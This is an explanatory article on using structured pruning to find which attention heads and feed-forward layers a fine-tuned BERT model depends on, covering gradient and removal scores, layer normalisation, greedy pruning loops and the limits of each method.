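# Which attention heads and feed-forward layers a fine-tuned transformer depends on: what pruning can show

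## Heads, feed-forward layers and what it means to depend on them

Pruning a neural network means removing some of its parts. Engineers first did it to make networks smaller and faster. Since about 2019, researchers have also used it to study language models. They take a model trained for some task, remove parts until performance drops too far, and treat the surviving parts as the ones the model uses. These models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's two main kinds of part are attention heads, which move information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers (MLPs, for "multi-layer perceptrons"), which transform the information held at each word. Each head or whole MLP is a *component*, the unit that this kind of pruning keeps or removes.

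In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) applied the method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They came to doubt that the map meant what they had hoped. Understanding their reasons requires some knowledge of how BERT works.

### Inside one layer

BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. In the smaller version, BERT-base, the vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers, which share a structure but have different weights. The model has about 110 million parameters, with 12 attention heads and one MLP in each layer (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). That makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 components.

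Attention comes first in each layer. For every pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, head $h$ computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, which sets how much of token $j$'s information goes into the update for token $i$:

$$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)_i = W_o^h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_v^h x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_q^h x_i)^\top (W_k^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The four $W$ matrices belong to that head alone. The softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's internal width, $d_h$, is 64 in BERT-base.

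Vaswani and colleagues described the heads a little differently: they laid the heads' results end to end and multiplied the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the twelve outputs. (The equivalence matters here, because a term in a sum is something one can sensibly take out.)

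The MLP comes second. It expands each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It does this for each token separately, so only the heads can carry information from one token to another. Excluding the small bias terms, an MLP has about 4.7 million weights and a head has about 197,000, so removing one MLP removes as many weights as removing 24 heads.

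Each block adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the *residual stream*, which is the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. In BERT the total is not quite a plain sum, because the model normalises it after every addition, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes. Many later models normalise at a different point.

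### Switching a component off

To remove components without rebuilding the network, researchers multiply each output by a mask variable. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a variable $\xi_h$ on each head, and Prasanna and colleagues added a variable $\nu$ for each MLP. With LN for the normalisation step, a BERT layer then turns its input $x$ into its output $x'$ like this:

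$$z = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)\Big), \qquad x' = \mathrm{LN}\big(z + \nu\, \mathrm{MLP}(z)\big)$$

When every variable is 1, the equations describe ordinary BERT. Setting $\nu = 0$ removes the MLP and leaves only the residual path, so the second equation becomes $x' = \mathrm{LN}(z)$. Setting all twelve $\xi_h$ to 0 removes attention in the same way, giving $z = \mathrm{LN}(x)$. If only one $\xi_h$ is 0, the residual path and the other eleven heads still contribute.

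A *mask* for the whole model is a list of 156 ones and zeros. There are $2^{156}$ such lists, roughly $9 \times 10^{46}$, which is too many to try, so practical methods rank components by an estimated importance score.

To find a head's effect, one has to run the model again with the head masked and examine the output. Subtracting the head's vector from the final sum is not enough, because the vector also forms part of the input to every later layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that later blocks respond non-linearly to a changed input.

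### Fine-tuning, GLUE and the random seed

In pre-training, BERT learns to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another, using about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then adapts these general-purpose weights to a particular task. The experimenter adds a small classifier with random weights, which takes the final vector of a special token at the start of the text and produces one score per label. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights, old and new, on labelled examples. For a task with two labels, the classifier added to BERT-base has 1,536 weights, and all the other weights start from their pre-trained values.

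Most of this work uses tasks from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. They included tasks with little training data to favour models that share general linguistic knowledge across tasks.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another | 392,000 | accuracy |
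| QQP | Whether two Quora questions mean the same | 363,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | accuracy |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review sentence is positive | 67,000 | accuracy |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 5,700 | Pearson correlation |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,500 | accuracy |
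| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | under 1,000 | accuracy |

WNLI is a poor test because its training and development data contain similar sentences with opposite labels. Prasanna and colleagues treat their own results on it as unreliable.

Fine-tuning involves random choices, and a *seed* is the number that fixes them for a given run. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists three sources of randomness: the classifier's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The pre-trained weights are the same in every run, so head 3 of layer 5 starts out as the same head each time, and it is meaningful to compare maps across seeds.

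The random seeds used in fine-tuning can change a model's accuracy by several percentage points. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, with separate seeds for the classifier's initial weights and the data order. On RTE, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points over all 625 runs. The standard deviation averaged 6.6 points among runs that differed only in data order, and 6.7 among runs that differed only in the classifier's initial weights. Varying either seed alone therefore produced nearly the whole spread, even though the classifier holds only 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

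Much of that spread comes from small datasets, where some runs fail. But runs with the same score can also give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by less than half a point, yet any two models disagreed, on average, on about one question in twenty.

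What a different seed changes also depends on the code. Prasanna and colleagues describe their five seeds as five random initialisations of the task-specific layer. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, the seed controlled initialisation and dropout but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all the runs saw the examples in the same order. Agreement between maps from such runs would not show whether the maps depend on data order.

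### Three things "depends on" can mean

Someone who says that a fine-tuned model depends on a certain head may mean that this trained model gets worse without it, which is a claim about *necessity*. Michel and colleagues tested this by masking one head at a time. In a translation model, only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention made a statistically significant difference, and half of those removals improved the translations. Most heads in their BERT model, fine-tuned on MNLI, could also be removed individually with little loss in performance. They call such a head "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification is important because the test keeps everything else in place.

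A set of components is *sufficient* if the model can do the task with only that set. Michel and colleagues ran a limited test of sufficiency by cutting a single BERT layer down to its best head while leaving the other eleven layers intact. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point whichever layer they chose, and none of the changes was statistically significant. When they removed heads from all layers together, they could remove only about 40% before accuracy fell noticeably, so heads that can be spared one layer at a time cannot all be spared at once.

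Another question is whether a model could learn the task without the head. To test the *trainability* of what remains, one removes some components, resets the others to their pre-trained weights and fine-tunes again. Prasanna and colleagues did this even with subnetworks made of components that pruning had rejected, and many of those learned their tasks fairly well. Such a result shows what the remaining pre-trained weights can be trained to do, but not what the original fine-tuned model was doing with them.

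A toy case shows how far the answers can come apart. Take a one-layer model with heads A, B and C that must label a review positive if it contains the word "good" and negative otherwise. Let $x$ be 1 if the word is there and 0 if not, with equal numbers of each. The classifier answers "positive" when a number $s$ is above zero. Suppose that after training the residual path contributes 1, A and B each contribute $2x$, and C contributes $-2$ whatever the review contains:

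$$s = 1 + 2\xi_A x + 2\xi_B x - 2\xi_C$$

Suppose also that retraining lets any surviving head learn to add whatever amount is useful, whether or not the word is present, while the residual path still contributes 1.

| Heads kept | $s$ without "good" | $s$ with "good" | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| A, C (or B, C) | −1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
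| A, B | 1 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| A (or B) | 1 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| C | −1 | −1 | 50% | 100% |
| none | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Only head C is necessary, but it is useless by itself because it never responds to the word. A and B do detect the word, but a test that removes one head at a time would miss both because either can replace the other. The smallest sufficient sets are A with C and B with C. A pruning procedure would return one of these, and which one would depend on accidents of scoring or training. Any single head is enough to learn the task when the model is retrained. The last row fails even after retraining because, with no heads left, no information about the word can reach the position that the classifier uses.

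### From compression to analysis

Pruning was used to compress networks long before anyone used it to find out which parts of a network matter. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) cites work going back to 1990, including methods that remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming accuracy. The usual technique was *magnitude pruning*, which deletes the individual weights closest to zero, wherever they are in the network. *Structured pruning* removes whole components.

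Structured pruning is much more useful than magnitude pruning for mapping which components a model depends on, because it keeps or removes each head and MLP as a whole. When Prasanna and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, every head and MLP lost between 42% and 57% of its weights. This made the model smaller but hardly showed which heads were in use.

Pruning is also of theoretical interest because of Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which is a claim about trainability. It holds that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same initial weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most as many training steps. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) later reported that the effect hardly appears in deeper networks trained with large learning rates, unless one uses a modified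 procedure called weight rewinding. The question is also different for BERT, because its subnetworks restart from pre-trained weights and only the classifier is random.

In 2019, research on removing heads turned towards analysis. Michel and colleagues were still partly interested in speed, and measured a speed gain of up to 17.5% from removing half of BERT's heads. A few months later Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, disabled BERT's 144 heads one at a time to learn what they did. They kept each head running but made it weight all tokens equally, which differs from setting $\xi_h$ to zero. In every task they tried, disabling some heads raised performance, by as much as 1.2 percentage points on MRPC. Also in 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues pruned heads from a translation model and found that the last ones removed tended to have syntactic functions.

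Anna Rogers, who co-wrote both BERT studies, described a plan in The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. If BERT can do without so many of its parts, one could prune it down to the essential ones and study what they do, using pruning "as a technique for model analysis rather than model compression". The plan assumes that the remaining parts are essential in a stronger sense than A was in the toy model, where B would have worked just as well.

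## Scoring one component at a time: removal and gradients

The simplest way to find out whether a model needs a component is to switch it off and measure the damage. The *direct score* of a component $c$ is the performance of the whole model $M$ minus its performance without $c$:

$$D_c = P(M) - P(M_{\setminus c})$$

A positive score means that the component helps, and a negative one means that the model does better without it. Some papers instead report the change after removal, which reverses the signs. The score can also use the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It is then the loss without the component minus the loss with it, so a positive score still means that the component helps.

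The drawback is that every component needs its own run over the evaluation data. BERT-base needs 157 runs, one for the intact model and one for each of its 156 components. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, 64 MLPs and 4,608 attention heads. They removed the MLPs one at a time but judged this infeasible for the heads. On a few tasks, removing a single MLP raised or lowered accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

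Accuracy is also a coarse measure. The SST-2 development set has 872 sentences, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.11 percentage points, and any head whose removal changes no answers scores zero. The loss is finer because it also changes when the model gives the same answer with less confidence.

### What single removals showed in 2019

In the translation model of Michel and colleagues, removing any one of eight encoder heads had a statistically significant but small effect. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and removing one head changed that score by between −0.53 and +0.24. With 96 tests at a significance threshold of 1%, about one head would pass by chance. Eight is well above that, although the result for any one of them could still be due to chance.

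Unlike BERT, the translation model had some layers that needed more than one head. When Michel and colleagues removed all but the best head from the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which gives the decoder access to the source sentence, the model's score fell by 13.56 BLEU points. They also repeated the test with the best head chosen on separate data, to check that the results didn't depend on chance. One head was still enough in every BERT layer, but in only half of the translation model's attention layers.

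They then tested whether the same heads matter on different data. For BERT, they removed each head in turn and compared the effects on MNLI's two validation sets, one of which comes from different kinds of text than the training data. For the translation model, they used a second, out-of-domain test set. The correlation between the effects was above 0.5 in both cases, and they concluded that the most important heads were "universally" important. That seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained and each comparison involved one trained model doing one task.

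### From removal to a gradient

To score all the heads at once, Michel and colleagues used the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask variable $\xi_h$. In a mask, $\xi_h$ is either 0 or 1, but nothing in the equations prevents it from taking values in between. Let $\mathcal{L}(x, \xi_h)$ be the loss on example $x$ when every other mask variable is 1. Taylor's theorem gives the exact effect of removing the head:

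$$\mathcal{L}(x,0) - \mathcal{L}(x,1) = -\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1} + \frac{1}{2}\left.\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h^2}\right|_{\xi_h=c}$$

for some $c$ between 0 and 1. A first-order estimate keeps the first term and drops the second. In other words, it takes the slope of the loss at the intact model and extends it in a straight line to the point where the head is gone. The estimate is good if the loss really is close to a straight line over that distance.

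The slope is cheap to compute. Since $\xi_h$ affects the model only by multiplying the head's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}$$

where the product runs over all the tokens in the example. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the right-hand factor for every head in the same pass. Michel and colleagues take the absolute value and average it over the data:

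$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

This is the *gradient score*. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass over the data, however many heads the model has. A head scores highly only if its output is large in a direction to which the loss is sensitive, so even a large output scores zero if its direction makes no difference to the loss.

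Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues derived the method in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) for feature maps, the units they removed from image-recognition networks. They dropped the second-order term mainly because it required a lot of computation. They also assumed that the units were independent, while acknowledging that this is not true in practice.

### Why the absolute value

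*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) explains that a negative derivative marks a supportive head, because scaling the head up would lower the loss, while a positive one marks a head that does harm on that example. Many heads help on some examples and harm on others, so a plain average would let the positive and negative values cancel.

Training makes the cancellation worse. Molchanov and colleagues note that the average derivative tends towards zero as training converges. For that reason, Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, drops the first-order term and uses the second-order one. But the derivatives on individual examples still vary. If they follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $0.8\sigma$.

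The gradient score therefore estimates how far removing the head would move the loss on a typical example, up or down, rather than how much it would raise the average loss. A head that lowers the loss on half the examples and raises it equally on the other half gets a high score, even though removing it might not change the average loss.

Some evidence suggests that ignoring the sign is also better for pruning. Molchanov and colleagues measured exactly how removing each feature map changed the loss of a network that identifies bird species. Pruning first the maps whose removal changed the loss least, in either direction, preserved more accuracy than pruning first those whose removal lowered the loss most.

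The score also depends on when the absolute value is taken. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses the score of Michel and colleagues but sums over a batch of examples before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative values from different examples in a batch can then cancel, so the result depends partly on the batch size.

### Two heads that can replace each other

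The toy model with heads A, B and C shows what these scores can miss. Its output was $s = 1 + 2\xi_A x + 2\xi_B x - 2\xi_C$, with $x = 1$ for reviews that contain "good". Suppose its loss is the usual one for two labels, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a positive review and $\ln(1+e^{s})$ for a negative one.

| Removed | Fall in accuracy | Rise in average loss | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | 0 points | 0.13 | 0.05 |
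| C | 50 points | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| A and B together | 50 points | 0.63 | 0.05 each |

A and B each have a direct accuracy score of zero, although losing both is ruinous. (Head C illustrates the cancellation problem. Its derivative is +0.09 on positive reviews and −0.54 on negative ones, so averaging before taking the absolute value would give 0.22 instead of 0.32.)

Removing A does raise the loss a little, because the model becomes less confident. But the increase is smaller if the model starts out very confident. Multiplying every contribution to $s$ by five, including the 1 from the residual path, leaves every answer the same under every mask. Removing A then raises the average loss by only 0.003, and A's gradient score is about 0.0000015, but removing A and B together raises the loss by 2.5.

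The gradient score for C is also far too low in this confident version. It is 0.03, but removing C raises the loss by 2.5. The loss is almost flat around the intact model, so a straight-line estimate from there misses the steep rise further on.

Real results can be just as ambiguous. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for heads that respond to annotation marks on chest X-rays instead of to the disease. Switching off the main suspected head changed 4.9% of predictions on annotated images and 5.2% on normal ones, not a significant difference. The paper acknowledges that the signal in that head could be weak, or that other heads could carry it too. Switching off three suspected heads together then changed 9.8% and 11.7% of predictions. The paper takes this as proof that the signal is spread over still more heads, but a weak signal would produce the same result.

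### MLPs, and comparing one layer with another

Prasanna and colleagues extended the gradient score to MLPs by using the mask variable $\nu$ in the same way:

$$I_{\mathrm{mlp}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \nu}\right|$$

One backward pass scores all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Michel and colleagues computed their scores on training data or a sample of it. Prasanna and colleagues used the GLUE development sets, on which they also measured the pruned model's performance. They therefore identified the components that matter for those examples, and did not expect the resulting subnetworks to generalise to other data.

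Both studies rescale the head scores before ranking them. Following Molchanov and colleagues, they divide each score by the $\ell_2$ norm of the scores in its layer, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\hat{I}_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} I_j^2}}$$

Raw gradient scores vary in scale with depth, which makes them hard to compare across layers. In the bird-recognition network, Molchanov and colleagues compared the ranking by gradient score with the ranking by exact removal. The rank correlation averaged 0.73 within a single layer but was only 0.14 across all layers. Normalising the scores raised the correlation across layers to 0.73.

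Normalisation can also turn a ranking upside down. Imagine one layer in which all twelve heads have a raw score of 0.001, and another with one strong head and eleven weaker ones:

| Heads | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, all twelve | 0.001 | 0.289 |
| Second layer, strongest head | 0.10 | 0.949 |
| Second layer, each of the other eleven | 0.01 | 0.095 |

The eleven weaker heads in the second layer have ten times the raw score of any head in the first layer, but they now rank below the first-layer heads and would be pruned before them.

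This happens because the squared scores in every layer must add up to 1. At least one of a layer's twelve heads will therefore have a normalised score of 0.289 or more, however little the layer matters. When the surviving heads on a pruning map are spread over many layers, some of that spread may come from the normalisation rather than the model.

The same step would be useless for MLPs, because each layer has only one and every MLP would score exactly 1. Prasanna and colleagues leave the MLP scores as they are, so head and MLP scores are not on a common scale. Their procedure ranks the two kinds of component separately.

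They also found that most heads and MLPs have low scores at any given stage of pruning, and judged that these "could all be pruned with about equal success". When many scores are nearly equal, small differences between them determine the order of pruning.

### How close the gradient comes to the truth

The rank correlation of 0.73 comes from an image network. For another image network, trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 after normalisation. Optimal Brain Damage, which uses a second-order term, reached 0.72 on that network without normalisation.

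*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the same approximation in language models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang mostly used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces for an altered prompt, rather than setting it to zero. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of this replacement, relying on the same linear approximation. If the replacement is zero, the estimate is the gradient score for one example before its sign is dropped, multiplied by −1.

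The errors were often large. For the five components with the largest true effects in each test, Zhang and Wang found an average error of between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change, and little from the component itself, so low-compute corrections based only on the component are unlikely to remove much of it. Zhang and Wang instead compute the missing second-order term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. On GPT-2 and two other models, this removed roughly 78% to 90% of the error, including when the replacement was zero. On one task with unusually large changes, however, a single correction overshot and made the estimates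 worse, so they had to apply it in several smaller steps.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways a gradient can miss an important component. First, attention may be saturated, with a head putting nearly all its weight on one token, so that small changes hardly shift it although a large change would. Second, a component may have large positive and negative effects that cancel out in the gradient.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error, and each component's error tended to be in the same direction across prompts. A modest number of exact measurements can therefore correct many of the other estimates. On a task of completing factual statements, this correction cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

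Measuring each component directly is feasible for a model as small as BERT-base, but the exact scores are not always a better guide to pruning than gradient scores. Michel and colleagues found that removing heads in order of gradient score worked better than removing them in order of directly measured score. This may be partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. Another reason is that pruning removes many heads together, and neither score measures their combined effect.

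### Other ways to score a component

*Attention attribution* was an early attempt to look beyond the slope at one point. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, start with all the attention weights in a layer set to zero and raise them to their actual values in 20 equal steps, adding up the gradients on the way. With $A$ for the attention weights of the whole layer, $A_h$ for those of head $h$, and $F$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the score is

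$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha, \qquad I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max \mathrm{Attr}_h(A)\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so each pair of tokens gets its own value.

The exact effect of a single head on the loss is the integral of the loss's derivative as that head's mask variable rises from 0 to 1, however curved the loss is. Attention attribution does not compute this integral, because it scales all the heads in a layer together and then keeps only the largest entry for each head. A head with one strong link between two tokens can therefore outrank a head with many moderate links that matter more in total.

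Hao and colleagues compared attention attribution with the gradient score and the direct accuracy score on BERT, using 200 examples for each of four tasks. Attention attribution did much better than the direct score and was competitive with the gradient score. The clearest gap between those two was on MNLI with only 10% of the heads left, where the model kept about 60% accuracy when pruned by attention attribution and about 40% when pruned by gradient score. The latter is only slightly better than the 35% from always guessing the most common label.

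A newer variant adds information about where a head looks. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, noticed that some heads with low gradient scores paid close attention to the words that decide a review's sentiment. They combine the gradient score with attention entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of attention that goes to token $i$. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. With both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined score is

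$$\mathrm{HIES}_h = \alpha\, \hat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)(1 - \hat{E}_h)$$

where $\hat{E}_h$ is the entropy and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

When Choi and colleagues removed 10% of BERT's heads, the combined score averaged 86.50 across eight GLUE tasks and the gradient score averaged 86.42. At 50%, the averages were 81.43 and 79.50. More than half of that gap comes from one task, CoLA, and Choi and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each task and pruning level, an advantage the gradient score did not have. The combined score is also harder to use for mapping which heads the model depends on, because entropy describes a head's attention pattern and not the effect of removing the head. A head can be kept because its attention is focused, even if the model makes little use of it.

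*Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) moves further from estimating the effect of removing a head. It scores each head by multiplying the sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value weights, and recomputes the scores after every removal because earlier scores become outdated. With about 20% of its heads left, their BERT model's accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08%. They compared the method with attention entropy and random removal, but not with the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. It is also unclear what their score measures, since a large gradient shows that the output is sensitive to small changes in the weights, not that the head's present output is useful.

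Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) return to direct measurement in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They mask each head of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in turn and record how much the loss rises on several hundred reasoning problems. Masking a head occasionally makes the loss rise sharply on a few problems, which can dominate an average, so they split the problems into three or five subsets and use the median increase across subsets. For example, if the loss rises by 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.60 on five subsets, the mean is 0.13 but the median is 0.01.

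In their development runs, medians gave more stable rankings than means, though they report no figures for this. But with medians, a head that matters a great deal for a rare kind of problem may look unimportant. In Llama-3 the high-scoring heads were mostly in layers 11 to 14 and at the two ends of the model, while in Mistral they were concentrated in the first few layers.

Sheth and colleagues did not measure the MLPs, but gave each one the average score of the heads in its layer. They then used the scores to decide which individual weights to delete. When they deleted half of Llama-3's weights, accuracy on a set of yes/no questions fell to 6.9%, compared with 51.7% for a rival method that does not use head scores. They attribute the low accuracy to not measuring the MLPs directly.

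One can also check a score by removing the heads it ranks highest. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) combines the size of a head's contribution with the direction in which it pushes the prediction. For correctly identified positive cases, removing the top six heads by the combined score lowered F1, a measure of classification quality, by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for direction alone and 0.007 for size alone. For correctly identified negative cases, removing the top six by direction alone lowered F1 by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for the combined score. Such a check can confirm that the chosen heads matter as a group, but it cannot show whether the score missed other important heads.

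### How far a single score reaches

Which heads are important depends on the kind of task as well as the model, but scores partly carry over between related tasks. Hao and colleagues found that attribution scores correlated strongly between BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, RTE and MRPC, which all involve comparing two sentences. The important heads for SST-2, which involves judging the sentiment of one sentence, were different from those for RTE and MRPC.

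The score also depends on how the component is removed. Setting its output to zero can give a different result from replacing it with an average, and later layers may partly compensate for the loss. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, therefore presents its removals as a "head-removal sensitivity test" and does not claim that zero is the only correct replacement.

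A direct score near zero for head 3 of layer 5 is evidence that this particular fine-tuned model does about as well on these examples without that head, provided that the other 155 components stay in place. The head may still compute something useful that another head duplicates. A low gradient score is weaker evidence, because it shows only that scaling down the head's output slightly barely changes the loss.

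## Searching for a small set of components that is enough

Scoring heads one at a time does not show which ones can be removed together, so researchers look for a sufficient set by removing many components at once and checking whether the rest can still do the task. BERT-base has far too many possible combinations of components to try them all, so they search in one of two ways. A *greedy* search removes the lowest-scoring components in batches and never puts any back. The other method attaches a gate to each component and uses gradient descent to learn which gates to close.

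### The greedy loop

Prasanna and colleagues start from a BERT-base model that they have already fine-tuned on one GLUE task. From then on its weights stay fixed and only the mask changes:

1. Compute gradient scores for all the remaining heads and MLPs, in one backward pass over the task's development set.
2. Mask the 10% of heads with the lowest scores (about 14 in the first round) and the one MLP with the lowest score.
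3. Measure the masked model on the same development set. If it keeps more than 90% of the full model's performance, go back to step 1.
4. When heads and MLPs can no longer go together, carry on with heads alone, and then with MLPs alone, for as long as performance stays above the same line.

The heads and MLPs that remain after pruning are the *good subnetwork* for that task and seed. On QNLI, the remaining heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the remaining MLPs were mostly in the middle layers.

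The loop recomputes the scores in every round because removing one head can change another head's score, as the toy model with heads A, B and C shows. A and B each detect the word "good", and each has a gradient score of only 0.05 because the other can replace it. C has a score of 0.32. Suppose the loop removes one head per round and removes A first. Accuracy stays at 100%, but B is now the only detector, and its score rises to 0.27. Removing B as well would cut accuracy to 50%, so the loop stops with B and C, which is one of the two smallest sufficient sets.

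Now suppose the loop removes two heads per round. It removes A and B, which have the lowest scores, and the model fails the test. The loop stops with all three heads, although two would have been enough. Removing 14 of BERT's heads at a time carries the same risk. When a batch fails, the model cannot lose all of those heads at that point, but it might still be able to lose some of them.

A greedy loop also stops the first time performance falls below the threshold. Removing a head sometimes improves a model, so when performance is just below the threshold, one more removal might have brought it back above. The good subnetwork is therefore sufficient by the chosen standard, but there may well be smaller sufficient sets.

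### What 90% means

The stopping rule looks the same for every task, but it isn't equally strict. A model that always gives the most common label already gets 53% on RTE and 68% on MRPC. Using the scores that Prasanna and colleagues report, one can work out how much of the fine-tuned model's advantage over this trivial strategy has to survive:

| Task | Always the most common label | Full model | 90% line | Share of the advantage left at the line |
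|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35% | 84% | 75.6% | 83% |
| SST-2 | 51% | 93% | 83.7% | 78% |
| QQP | 63% | 91% | 81.9% | 68% |
| MRPC | 68% | 84% | 75.6% | 48% |
| RTE | 53% | 63% | 56.7% | 37% |
| WNLI | 56% | 34% | 30.6% | none to begin with |

On RTE, a subnetwork can lose almost two thirds of what fine-tuning achieved and still count as good. The maps for MNLI and RTE therefore differ partly because the pruning loop could do more damage to the RTE model than to the MNLI model. On WNLI, the extreme case, the full model does worse than the trivial strategy, so the loop pruned away the whole model without reaching its stopping threshold.

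Using one development set for scoring, stopping and testing also biases the map towards components that happen to suit those sentences, and makes the stopping point depend partly on chance. On the 872 sentences of SST-2's development set, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so another sample of the same size could easily have ended the loop a round earlier or later.

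The effect of choosing heads on separate data instead of the test data seems to depend on the model. When Michel and colleagues chose each layer's best head on separate data, BERT's accuracy changed by no more than 0.12 percentage points for any layer. In the translation model's most sensitive layer, the drop grew from 13.56 to 18.89 BLEU points, although the second measurement also used a different test set.

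### Heads and MLPs, pruned together and apart

Prasanna and colleagues also ran the pruning loop on heads alone and on MLPs alone. They report the shares that remained as "49% vs 22% for heads, 75% vs 50% for MLPs", without saying which number belongs to which experiment. In the same sentence, they say that fewer heads or MLPs remain when they prune the two separately, so the smaller number in each pair should come from separate pruning.

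The subnetworks' sizes support this reading. In BERT-base's layers, heads hold one third of the weights and MLPs hold two thirds. Keeping 49% of the heads and 75% of the MLPs therefore leaves 66% of the weights, which fits the 50–70% that Prasanna and colleagues report for their good subnetworks. The opposite reading would leave only 41%.

| What the loop could remove | Heads left | MLPs left | Weights left |
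|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 22% (about 32) | all 12 | 74% |
| MLPs only | all 144 | 50% (6) | 67% |
| Both | 49% (about 71) | 75% (9) | 66% |

According to the paper's appendix, pruning both heads and MLPs removes a larger total number of components, but by these figures pruning heads alone removes about 112 and pruning both removes about 76. Joint pruning does remove the most weights, though only slightly more than pruning MLPs alone.

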